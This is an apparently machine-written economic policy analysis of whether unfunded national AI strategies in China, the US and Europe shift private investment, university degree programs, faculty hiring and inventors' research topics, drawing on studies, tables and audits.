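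Wei and colleagues interviewed five people in Beijing to find out why. The best venture capital firms can raise money without the government and dislike its conditions. Local governments usually want a fund to invest in their own area, and expect private investors to put in two or three times as much as the government does. Firms that accept these terms often struggle to raise money elsewhere. Wealthy coastal provinces can ensure that a fund reaches up to 70% of its target, but some northern provinces contribute no more than 10%.

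Officials' careers also explain some of the gap. Announcing a large target immediately shows enthusiasm for Beijing's priorities, while a failed investment can lead to an accusation of wasting state assets. Local leaders therefore publicize the target and hold back the cash. Most move on after a few years, and their successors prefer to start their own funds. In 2021 Shenzhen, one of the country's richest cities, closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them.

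A private investor can learn little from a fund's target, because a weak local government can set one as easily as a strong one. Money already paid in is better evidence. The national semiconductor fund created in 2014 raised 139 billion yuan against a target of 120 billion, but its backers included the finance ministry, an arm of the state development bank and the state tobacco company. Its success shows what the Chinese state can pay for, not how private investors respond to a signal.

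### Does state venture money attract private money?

State funds may bring in private investors who would otherwise have stayed away, by finding good companies and sharing the risk of backing them. They may also take the best deals, or push up prices until private investors leave. Experts cited in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* feared that plentiful public money was driving professional investors out of early funding rounds and into later ones, where it is easier to see which companies will succeed.

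Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, found the opposite. They used a 2014 change to the national Budget Law that made it harder for cities to subsidize companies. Cities that had relied heavily on subsidies had the most to replace, and many turned to venture investment. The researchers compared them with cities that had relied on subsidies less. A city whose earlier subsidies were 1% higher later had 0.38% more state venture deals and 0.35% more private ones. Before the reform, the two groups had shown similar trends in state venture deals.

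This is a better test than comparing cities with and without state funds, because the pressure came from a national law. But the law led cities to cut subsidies as well as expand venture investment, and private investors may have welcomed the end of subsidies to their companies' competitors. The study also counts deals rather than yuan, so a private fund that takes a small share in a state-led round counts as a private deal.

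Isabelle Zhang, a doctoral candidate in law writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), reached a more negative conclusion after comparing 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, before and after each set up a state venture program. Early-stage venture investment rose, but fewer new companies started overall. The number grew in the sectors the programs favored and fell in the rest. In interviews, venture investors and their advisers said that private funds follow official priorities to get later funding and easier regulatory approval and stock market listings.

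The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Cheng and colleagues counted private venture deals and Isabelle Zhang counted new companies. Both found fewer new companies. Private investors can do more deals in a city while founders there start fewer companies, if the money goes to a narrower set of companies.

Fang and colleagues' finding that supported industries gain new companies also fits. The study compares supported industries with others. If founders leave the other industries for supported ones, the comparison counts each move twice, as a gain in the supported industry and a loss in the other, so the estimated effect is larger than any increase in the total number of new companies.

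The evidence on innovation conflicts more directly. Cheng and colleagues found that patents attracted more citations where cities switched from subsidies to venture investment. Isabelle Zhang found fewer invention patents, which examiners review closely, and more design patents, which get less scrutiny. One possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues effectively compared state venture capital with subsidies, while Zhang compared it with no program. State venture capital could be better for innovation than subsidies but worse than no program.

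Evidence from AI companies comes closest to separating the effect of the government's choice from the effect of its money. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces $912 billion that Chinese state venture funds invested in the decade to mid-2023. About 23% went to AI companies, close to the 21% share in private funds' portfolios. Among AI companies that received both state and private investment, the state fund nearly always invested first.

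Private investors were much more likely to invest in a company after a state fund had picked it directly than after state money had reached it through another fund. Beraja and colleagues concluded that private investors respond to the official choice rather than to the money. The effect was larger for companies that had produced little software before the investment, which were the ones investors knew least about. State funds tended to pick companies with weaker records, but those companies later produced software faster than companies with private backing.

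This result supports certification more strongly than most of the American and European evidence on grants does, and China's political system may explain the difference. Investors learn little from an American official's approval about whether a technology works. But when a Chinese city decides to put money into a company as a shareholder, investors can infer that local officials are likely to help the company with permits, contracts and land.

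The order of investment is still weak evidence of cause. State funds may choose companies that private investors were about to back, and comparing who invested first leaves out every company that private investors never backed. Too much state control may also hurt start-ups. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a survey of the research, reports that start-ups seem to do worse when a wholly government-owned firm manages the venture fund that backs them, although some state ownership may help a company win approval for a stock market listing.

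### The national fund and the new five-year plan

China's planning ministry announced plans for a national guidance fund on March 6, 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Plan to establish a CNY 1 trillion National Venture Capital Guidance Fund*. The central government launched the fund on December 26 with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of its own money, and it hopes to mobilize 1 trillion yuan in all, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). In the nine months between, investors could respond only to the announcement.

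The money will pass through three regional funds, based around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the southern area that includes Hong Kong. The government wants local governments, state-owned companies, financial institutions and private investors to add to it, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). In February 2026, a senior science ministry official described a fund with an estimated total size of 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026).

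The results of earlier funds are a reason for caution about that figure. If the national fund reached its target and private investors supplied 15% of the capital, the share found in the 2016 audit, they would contribute 150 billion yuan, the central government 100 billion, and local governments and other state bodies the remaining 750 billion. If the fund raised only 40% of its target, as guidance funds had by 2019, the same private share would come to 60 billion.

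The new fund may do better because it is meant for young, small companies, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that state funds have preferred older and larger companies than private investors do. Regional funds also have less reason than a city to insist that a company move to a particular place.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the older practice of naming technologies. The Communist Party's recommendations for it, adopted in October 2025, call for the use of AI throughout the economy and list future industries such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-controlled robots. Local officials have again received a long list, and the central government is aware of the risk. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Central support for an industry also often lapses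 within a year or two, and share prices already reflect this.

International comparisons of private investment leave out much of the state money that follows such lists. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) repeats a warning from Stanford's latest AI Index that figures for private investment are not directly comparable with state-backed finance. Beraja and colleagues traced state venture money in China, and the AI share came to about $210 billion over ten years, or $21 billion a year. Stanford put China's private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion. The two figures are based on different definitions of an AI company, so their ratio means little, but a study that used only the private figure would miss most of China's response to its own plan.

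## University programs, hiring and researchers' choice of topic

In response to China's 2017 plan, provinces and cities provided money and universities created degree programs. A university may take up a subject that a government has named because it needs students and may need official permission to open a program. It also rises in rankings when its professors publish widely cited papers, which is easier in a large and growing field. Researchers deciding whether to change topics weigh jobs, grants and citations against leaving a subject that took years to learn. A priority statement without funding directly changes few of these incentives, but it can change what universities expect officials to permit and what young researchers expect employers to want.

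### AI degrees in China

In April 2018, nine months after the State Council made AI a priority, China's Ministry of Education set targets for universities in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. By 2020, they were to open 50 AI schools, research institutes or interdisciplinary centers, create 100 majors combining AI with another subject, publish 50 textbooks and put 50 AI courses online.

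The plan has no budget. The ministry pointed to its existing science spending and told provinces and universities to coordinate their own resources. Instead of new money, it offered higher graduate enrollment targets and a shift toward AI in national talent programs such as the Chang Jiang Scholars, which supports leading professors. A larger quota lets a university admit students it would otherwise turn away, so it is valuable even without a grant.

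The ministry approved 35 universities to offer an undergraduate AI degree in 2018 and another 180 in 2019, according to the *South China Morning Post*'s *AI is the fastest expanding discipline in China's universities*. *Universities cater to AI study demand* (Zou, 2026) puts the total at more than 600 in 2026. Prest (2020), an analyst at the British Council, which promotes British education abroad, lists the five fastest-growing degrees after AI in the 2019 round. All were in fields close to AI, including data science, smart manufacturing and robotics, and together with AI they made up 548 of the 1,672 new programs, about a third.

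The growth of AI degrees in China is the largest and best-documented response by universities to a priority statement, but Chinese universities need the ministry's approval to open a new degree. The totals therefore depend on both how many universities wanted an AI degree and how many the ministry approved. If 300 universities had already wanted one in 2017, the ministry could have produced the same steep rise by approving 35 and then 180 of them, without the plan having influenced any university. The number of applications before and after 2018 would be a better measure of the plan's influence than the number of approvals.

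Market demand is the main alternative explanation. Zou credits both national strategy and the market, citing a McKinsey projection that China could be short of up to 4 million AI professionals by 2030. The timing is modest evidence that demand did not drive the early surge. More than a third of the 600 approvals came in the first two rounds, years before ChatGPT, and the number rose from 35 to 180 while investment in Chinese AI companies was falling by a third. Demand could still explain the surge, because a new degree takes time to prepare and some universities approved in 2019 probably made their decision near the investment peak of 2018.

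Later growth is harder to credit to the 2018 plan. Chatbots drew students to the subject from late 2022, and in 2023 five government bodies ordered universities to overhaul about 20% of their degree programs by 2025, which is closer to a command than to a signal. Universities added 10,200 undergraduate programs between 2021 and 2025 and cut or suspended 12,200, according to a 2026 opinion article in Caixin Global. AI degrees were spreading while the total number of programs shrank, so some of their growth displaced other subjects.

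At least 90 universities in China's elite tier now have an AI school. MyCOS, a Chinese education research institute that Zou cites, noted that universities often create these schools by combining their existing computer science, big data and automation programs. Some of the schools contain little that is new, much like the companies that described themselves as AI companies to obtain subsidies, although a merged department may still teach its students something different.

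The writer in Caixin Global warned that universities were following one another into popular fields and that officials were treating the number of new programs as a measure of their own performance. Many teachers also have little experience of the subjects they now have to teach. Fang Fuquan, the president of Capital Normal University, told *Beijing News* that AI is a technology, not a science, and worried that universities would neglect mathematics, physics and the humanities. Jin Li, the president of Fudan University, objected that models change every few months and a skill in demand today may be obsolete tomorrow. The first students to enroll in the 2018 degrees graduated in 2023, into a field that language models had already changed. These criticisms are informed opinions, not measurements of what graduates know or earn.

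### Faculty posts

American universities don't need a ministry's permission to hire, so their job advertisements reflect their own judgment more directly. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has counted advertisements for computer science faculty every year for more than a decade. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2024) found 423 institutions looking for 865 tenure-track professors, down from close to 1,000 posts at 437 institutions a year earlier (Wills, 2022). Wills cautions that departments do not always hire in the area they advertise, or hire at all.

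The job site Academic Jobs reports 588 posts at 311 institutions for 2026. AI, data mining and machine learning made up 29% of these posts, the highest share on record, and cybersecurity made up another 21%. The AI share comes to about 171 posts, which may not be an increase. If the AI share in 2024 was above 20%, departments advertised more AI posts that year than in 2026. Departments seem to have protected AI posts while cutting others, which shows a change in priorities but not an expansion.

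The advertising data cannot separate the effect of Washington's statements from other influences. Wills also covered the 2020 hiring season, the first full one after Trump's 2019 executive order, but the order, like China's 2017 plan, reached everyone at once and left no unaffected group. Fields the order did not favor, such as computer graphics or programming languages, could serve as a comparison, but AI also differed from them in student numbers, grants and industry pay. High industry pay is especially hard to account for because it attracts students, which gives departments a reason to advertise, and also draws away people who might have filled the posts.

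Advice to job seekers better shows the pressures on individual researchers. In October 2025 Computational Complexity (2025), a long-running blog on theoretical computer science, told applicants that AI, data science and cybersecurity would draw the most interest. It recommended that they tie their research to those areas, or at least be open to teaching in them. The advice about teaching suggests that departments were hiring partly to staff crowded courses. A theorist can follow the advice about research by rewriting a research statement, which adds to the apparent supply of AI researchers even if the theorist doesn't take up a new problem.

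Britain and Canada do not appear to have a comparable yearly count of posts. Their strategies would also make poor tests of signaling, because the governments paid for academic posts, which would be the obvious reason for any rise in AI hiring. Canada's 2017 strategy came with 125 million Canadian dollars, partly to keep and attract leading academics, as Liu, Moshirian and colleagues note in *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, an early version of a study of AI inventors described below. Britain funded fellowships and doctoral places. The same problem applies to Germany, which promised at least 100 new AI professorships.

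### The price of a new subject

A university can open a degree within a year or two, but a professor who moves to a new subject loses the use of some of the expertise built up over a career. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subject, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes publishes a request for applications, which sets aside money for a topic that officials have chosen. Myers measured how closely the wording of each request resembled the abstracts of a scientist's earlier papers, and then looked at who applied.

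Scientists overwhelmingly applied when the request for applications matched their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less.

The 2018 working paper estimated that the NIH had to quadruple the funds, adding about $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity. Myers called this a qualitatively small difference, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The advocacy group American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) gives the example of a modest move in which a scientist switches from developing a vaccine for one virus to developing a vaccine for another, using the same research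 animal.

These figures are rough, though the sources agree that a small move is expensive. ACSH's summary of the working paper also mentions a premium of only about 65%, and the abstract of the published article gives no figure and says only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

By either figure, a request without funding is unlikely to move many scientists. Suppose a scientist has a one-in-five chance of winning an ordinary grant of $330,000 a year, so the expected funding is $66,000. The government then names a neighboring topic as a priority without adding money, and reviewers become more favorable to it. If the scientist needs four times the expected funding to switch topics, the chance of winning would have to rise from 20% to 80%. If 65% more is enough, it would have to rise to 33%. Reviewers who slightly favor a priority might raise the chance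 to 22% or 25%, which is enough only for scientists whose work was already close to the topic. The calculation assumes that scientists treat better odds and bigger grants as equivalent, and some may prefer the better odds.

The NIH also issues program announcements, which invite work on a topic without setting money aside for it. They are the closest thing in academic funding to an unfunded priority statement, and Myers describes them in the article's appendix. The prices above come from the funded requests, however, so they indicate how hard it is to get scientists to change topics, not how many respond to a program announcement.

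Funding doesn't always change researchers' topics permanently either. According to ACSH, scientists who won these targeted grants published 16% to 24% more, but many returned to their main interests when the grant ended. Myers's published conclusion is more favorable to targeted funding, because the scientists who pursue it tend to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Evidence from medical research may overstate how hard it is for AI researchers to change topics. A laboratory that starts studying a different virus may need new samples, safety approvals and equipment, while a researcher who moves from image recognition to language models can often keep the same software and much of the same mathematics. However, a biologist or lawyer who wants to work on AI could find the change harder than the scientists in Myers's data did.

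Researchers have good reason to stay with their topic. In a study of biomedical scientists, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, an increase of one standard deviation in specialization went with about 26% more citations per paper. This advantage shrank over a career but never disappeared. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* similarly reports that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others did in the first 12 years of a career, and more than others after that. Early switching may not itself lower output, because scientists also leave a topic when their work on it is going badly. This career pattern fits the account in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, in which scientists stay in a niche until they have made their reputation and then branch out.

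*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programs were less likely to be admitted if they came from another discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. If that holds for AI, a government that wants outsiders to enter the field may achieve more by connecting them with people who work in it than by telling them it is important.

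Researchers change topics under pressure. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues found it harder to win funding as US-China relations worsened, and that they changed their topics markedly. They were responding to lost funding and political risk, which are much stronger pressures than an official list of priorities.

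The best evidence that recognition alone can redirect science comes from prizes. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* compared topics associated with a prize with similar topics that had none. Over the next five to ten years, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers, and research funding did not explain the difference. The selection problem applies here too, since prize committees may pick topics that insiders already expect to grow. These committees usually consist of leading scientists in the field, whose colleagues will referee the newcomers' papers and sit on their hiring panels. A science ministry has less of that authority, so a young researcher might reasonably pay more attention to a prize than to a government list.

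### AI inventors in 42 countries

Only one large study tests how national AI policies affect the people who produce AI research. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues followed AI inventors in 42 countries from 2006 to 2019, using about 1.57 million patent filings. To identify the policies, they had a language model classify each description in an OECD policy database ten times, and kept the policies it classed as both national and about AI at least seven times.

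Liu, Moshirian and colleagues counted countries as treated after their first national AI policy. They used a stacked difference-in-differences method, grouping countries by the year of that policy and comparing each group only with countries that had not yet adopted one or never did. The usual method would also compare late adopters with early ones. If inventors in an early country are still gaining from a 2011 policy, that comparison makes the effect of another country's 2017 policy look smaller than it is. The researchers also compared each inventor with the same person's earlier record, so that differences in talent between countries would not distort the result.

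A patent counted as novel if nobody filed a closely similar one in the same year. After a country's first policy, the novel share of an inventor's patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 26%. The number of novel patents rose by 3.4% while the total number of AI patents fell by about 9%, so the decline came entirely from more conventional work.

The fall is relative, because patenting by inventors in countries with a policy still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Average citations per patent also fell by about 30%, though that estimate is only weakly significant.

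Liu, Moshirian and colleagues interpret this as inventors taking bigger risks. Novel patents were more likely than others to receive no citations, and also nearly twice as likely to be among the most cited 0.1%. Inventors also worked in about 5% fewer areas of AI. That agrees with Myers, since inventors seem to have gone deeper into subjects they knew instead of moving to new ones. But measured novelty could also rise if a country's inventors filed fewer patents. Some of the remaining patents would then count as novel only because fewer similar ones existed. The comparison covers patents worldwide, so this can explain only part of the increase.

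The results held when the researchers excluded the United States and China, and non-AI patents showed much smaller, mostly insignificant changes. When they assigned the policies to random years, only about 3% of the trials produced a comparable decline. However, countries whose number of AI inventors was already falling behind were more likely to adopt a policy, which casts some doubt on the researchers' argument that governments acted on AI's promise and not in response to a slump.

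Output began to recover about three years after the policy. By the eighth year, countries with a policy had significantly more patents in the most cited 1% than the comparison countries, though their total number of patents had still not caught up. The researchers call this dip followed by a larger gain a J-curve. The data end in 2019, so only countries that adopted their first policy in 2011, including the United States, can have data for an eighth year. A country that started in 2017 has at most two later years. The recovery therefore describes a few early adopters and may not apply to the many governments that published their first AI strategy at the end of the decade.

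The American results do not test the unfunded documents of 2016 and 2019 either. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues date American policy from the National Robotics Initiative of 2011, a research grant program. The share of National Science Foundation awards that went to AI rose from about 7% in 2010 to 10% in 2012. Most other policies in the sample also paid for something, such as research projects, scholarships or computing centers.

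The study comes closest to testing words without money when it separates the policies by type:

| Type of policy | Share of patents that are novel | Number of AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as strategies, coordinating bodies and consultations | No significant change (+0.4 points) | No significant change (−2%) |
| Financial support | +2.4 points | −9% |
| Computing, training and networks | +3.6 points | −14% |
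| Guidance and regulation | −2.3 points | −8% |

Strategies and coordinating bodies had no detectable effect, while policies that supplied money or infrastructure did. This is the most direct evidence that an AI strategy on its own does little to change what inventors work on, but it is far from conclusive. The estimate for novelty is too imprecise to rule out a gain of about 2.5 points, as large as the effect of financial support. Many strategies also date from 2017 to 2019, so the data cover them for two years or less. The categories overlap as well, because governments that publish strategies often fund research too.

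Both the number of patents and their novelty fell in several European countries. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues suspect that the cause was guidance and ethical standards, which were most common in Europe. Governments meant these to encourage trustworthy AI, but inventors may have found that they narrowed the range of acceptable projects. The researchers did not test this explanation. The EU's strict data protection law also took effect in May 2018, around the time many European governments published their AI strategies, and it could have had a similar effect on AI patents.

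The early version of the study reports almost the same declines in output but makes them its main finding and explains them differently. In that version, Liu and colleagues partly blame governments for backing the wrong projects and suggest that financial support may have steered inventors toward safer, incremental work. The later version finds that this support made inventors' patents more novel. In both versions, governance policies are the only type with no significant effect on the number of patents.

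The estimates of public money changed far more between versions. The estimate of the average annual American AI budget fell from about $6.5 billion in the early version to about $1.7 billion in the later one, while Saudi Arabia's rose from $4.9 billion to $6 billion. Such unstable totals make it even harder to tell funded strategies from unfunded ones.

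## Did private AI investment respond to American and European AI strategies?

An AI strategy might change where investors put their money even if it hardly changes what inventors patent. The United States is the natural test case because it attracts most of the world's private AI investment and its 2019 executive order named AI a priority without funding it.

### What the 2019 order changed

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) stated a preference for AI and also gave agencies specific instructions. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets from fiscal 2020 onward and, within 90 days of receiving each year's appropriations, report which programs the priority covered and how much they would spend on them. Six departments and agencies, including Defense and Energy, were to favor AI projects when allocating time on their supercomputers. Agencies were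 also to give outside researchers more access to government data and to consider AI a priority in existing fellowship programs. The budget office had 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI, partly to reduce barriers to its use.

Some of the order's directives are worth money to companies, since better data makes products cheaper to build and lighter regulation makes them easier to sell. A rise in investment after the order could therefore reflect these benefits as well as the signal it sent. But the benefits may not have been very new. Cornillie noted in *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* that some of the directives restated existing policy. Opening government data to AI researchers had been part of American strategy since at least October 2016.

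Outside experts mostly welcomed the order but doubted that it would achieve much without money. Amir Husain, who ran the AI developer SparkCognition, complained to Cornillie that there was "not a mention of a single cent in new funding". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that the initiative "likely will fall flat" without new funding. William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) expected officials to resist losing money from their own programs, according to Nextgov's *White House Unveils a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. Steve Harris of Dell's federal business was more hopeful, because some agencies had lacked a mandate to buy new technology. These predictions were about federal agencies, so they help little in judging how venture investors would react.

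The largest technology companies knew of the administration's interest in AI before the order. In December 2018 the White House invited the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm to discuss how to secure American dominance in AI and other technologies (O'Brien 2019, *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*). Any company that acted on what it heard there did so before the order was issued.

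### Investment before and after the order

The table combines Stanford HAI's figures for private AI investment with its counts of newly funded companies, most of which appear in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter. Both series are global. American companies received 55% to 64% of the money from 2013 to 2023, so the totals are a rough guide to American investment. The last column is Stanford HAI's estimate of what the federal government spent on AI contracts, grants and similar agreements.

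| Year | Private AI investment worldwide | Change on previous year | Newly funded AI companies worldwide | US federal AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $25.7 billion | – | 983 | $0.3 billion |
| 2018 | $43.1 billion | +68% | 1,234 | $0.5 billion |
| 2019 | $58.2 billion | +35% | 1,198 | $0.8 billion |
| 2020 | $73.8 billion | +27% | 1,406 | $1.2 billion |
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | +97% | 1,876 | $2.4 billion |
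| 2022 | $113.0 billion | −22% | 1,601 | $4.0 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | −8% | 1,891 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | $151.5 billion | +45% | 2,049 | $5.9 billion |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | +128% | 3,499 | – |

The order's estimated effect on private investment depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. A simple before-and-after comparison suggests a large effect, since average yearly investment rose from $34 billion in 2017 and 2018 to $66 billion in 2019 and 2020. But investment was already climbing before the order, its growth slowed afterward, and the number of newly funded companies fell slightly in 2019.

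| Assumption about 2019 without the order | Investment expected in 2019 | Apparent effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| It would have stayed at the 2018 level | $43.1 billion | +$15.1 billion |
| It would have risen by as many dollars as in 2018 | $60.5 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| It would have grown by the same percentage as in 2018 | $72.2 billion | −$14.0 billion |

The order seems unlikely to have driven away $14 billion. Growth of 68% was probably unsustainable, but the series does not show what the normal rate would have been.

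Other events also moved the totals. The slump in Chinese AI investment held down the world figure for 2019. Worldwide investment then doubled in 2021 and fell by 28% over the next two years, while the American order remained in force. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that interest rates and market sentiment can also move such series. Its data come from a different source than Stanford HAI's and exclude investment in publicly traded companies, so figures of this kind would not show whether Google or Microsoft responded to the order by spending more on their own research.

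Federal spending might be a better measure of the order's effect, because the order was addressed to agencies. It rose by about 65% in 2019 and 53% in 2020, but it had already risen by about 80% in 2018. Agencies may have moved money to AI as instructed. They may also have begun to describe existing projects as AI, since they now had to report a total. Stanford HAI starts counting an award when AI-related activity first appears in it, so a change of description would count as new spending. The starting level is also uncertain, because Bloomberg Government's analysis, reported by Cornillie, found $592 million of unclassified AI contracts in fiscal 2018, more than Stanford HAI's figure for contracts and grants together that year.

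### The AI Action Plan of 2025

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, is longer and more specific than the 2019 order. It makes 103 recommendations on subjects including data centers, exports, and interpretability research.

American private AI investment rose 160% in 2025, from about $110 billion to $285.9 billion. The annual figure is not enough to tell whether Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July, contributed. Trump had ordered officials in January to write the plan within 180 days, so investors knew for six months that it was coming. Some of the largest deals also came before the plan, including OpenAI's $40 billion raise in March, which equaled 23% of the year's increase.

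The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits what the government had done by August 27, 2026. Agencies had completed an administrative output for seven recommendations, partly carried out 54, and were still working on nine. The auditors could not verify progress on the other 33 from public records, and some of that work may be secret. Agencies made the most progress where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and less where the work depended on construction, appropriations, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

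| Area | What officials had produced | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Negotiated agreements giving agencies access to commercial AI systems | Good evidence that agencies buy AI better |
| Data centers on federal land | Four selected sites, and a company chosen to negotiate a lease at one site in South Carolina | A final lease there, or a finished project |
| Electricity grid | A $1.9 billion funding offer, and orders to six grid operators to justify or change their connection rules | Evidence of new transmission capacity or faster connections |
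| AI exports | A program with 78 applications | Named export packages and financing commitments |

Large data centers take years to build, and the Wilson Center attributes the lack of finished projects mainly to how hard it has become to build in the United States. The audit measures what agencies did, so it is not evidence that companies ignored the plan. It does show that after a year, investors had mostly documents and funding offers to go on.

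The plan is also no longer a clear example of a priority statement without funding. Besides the grid funding, the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, with at least $380 million from public funds and about $20 million from philanthropy. Other work predates the plan, as the Energy Department had identified 16 possible federal sites for data centers in April 2025, three months earlier.

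Private companies may have responded to one part of the plan, its call for a market in which buyers could purchase computing power for immediate or future delivery. The government has not created this market, but in August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing AI computing equipment. These platforms are close to what the plan proposed, but Nvidia had enough reason to pursue them anyway, because it sells more chips when its customers can finance them.

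### Public and private money compared

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress, urged the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year, which would have brought it to $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. Meeting the fiscal 2026 target would have taken a nearly tenfold increase in one year.

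Stanford HAI compares American private AI investment in 2025 alone with the $20.4 billion that the federal government spent on AI over the twelve years to 2024. Comparing spending within the same year is fairer. In 2024, private investors put in about $19 for every federal dollar.

This ratio makes signaling attractive in principle. If an official statement had raised American private investment by just 1% in 2025, it would have added about $2.9 billion, nearly as much as the government's entire non-defense budget for AI research. But nobody could detect an extra 1% in a total that rose 160% in a year, so the investment figures can't show whether unfunded statements are highly cost-effective or have no effect.

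The ratio of public to private AI investment in Europe depends heavily on definitions. Stanford HAI counts $3.7 billion of European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, almost half of it British, and $20.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that total AI investment in the 27 EU countries was about €257 billion in 2023. Excluding research, public bodies supplied about €64 billion of the remaining €224 billion, or 29%. The OECD estimate uses national economic statistics and covers spending on using AI across the economy, while Stanford HAI's private investment figure counts the money that AI companies raise.

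Whether Europe met its own goals also depends on these definitions. In 2018 the EU set a target of €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment, to be reached by the end of 2020 (Warso and Keseru 2026, *From Frameworks to Factories*). On the OECD's measure, EU investment was more than twelve times that in 2023. On Stanford HAI's measure, private investment in all of Europe, apparently including Britain, was still only about €18 billion in 2025.

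### Stargate

A company pledge announced alongside a president looks like the most direct response to a government's signal. On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced the Stargate project at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. These companies and the Emirati investment firm MGX planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centers by 2029, and the government contributed no money.

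Part of the project was already under way when Trump spoke. In March 2024, the technology news site The Information had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion data center project that included a supercomputer called Stargate. Construction had also begun on the first site, in Abilene, Texas. The group of partners and the upper figure of $500 billion were new.

The sums have since grown. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing power, beginning in 2027. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that by July 2026 OpenAI had raised its projected spending on computing up to 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* that a single campus in Ohio could cost more than $500 billion,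 Stargate's original upper figure, and that Nvidia was considering $250 billion in support for it. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus of the same size, 10 gigawatts, from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some spending more than once. Most are also contracts or forecasts. Eighteen months after the announcement, the project faced serious risks and had not yet shown that it could deliver infrastructure on the promised scale, according to a Data Center Knowledge article summarized in ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026). The New Mexico site was still under construction in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI expects it to have the computing power of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028.

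The White House event may have helped the partners raise money or get permits. But OpenAI's plans have grown well past the figure announced there, most likely because of demand for its products. Companies also did not need a presidential announcement to commit tens of billions of dollars. In 2025, Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon said it would invest more than $35 billion there by 2030.

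### InvestAI

At a Paris summit on February 11, 2025, three weeks after the Stargate announcement, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which aimed to mobilize €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion over five years, and von der Leyen said the EU would add €50 billion, but much smaller amounts have firm backing.

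| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| €200 billion | The overall target |
| €150 billion | The private pledge, conditional on simpler EU rules |
| €50 billion | The public share, drawn at least partly from existing programs |
| €20 billion | A planned fund for very large data centers, which had raised no private capital by April 2026 |
| €10 billion | Public money on offer for these data centers in July 2026, including contributions from member states |
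| €4.12 billion | The legal ceiling on the EU's contribution to its whole supercomputing partnership |
| About €1 billion | The money committed to the very large data centers by July 2026 |

Warso, research director at the European digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that the Commission often presents existing funding as new. In December 2018 it set a goal to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from two research and digital programs. In April 2026 it announced €1 billion, mostly from the same two programs, as a new achievement. The Commission cannot add new money on its own during the EU's seven-year budget, so it has little choice but to move existing funds.

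The private pledge is even harder to check. Warso and Keseru found that neither the Commission nor the companies had published details of how the money would be distributed. The participants largely decide which investments count, so they could keep the pledge by listing deals they would have made anyway.

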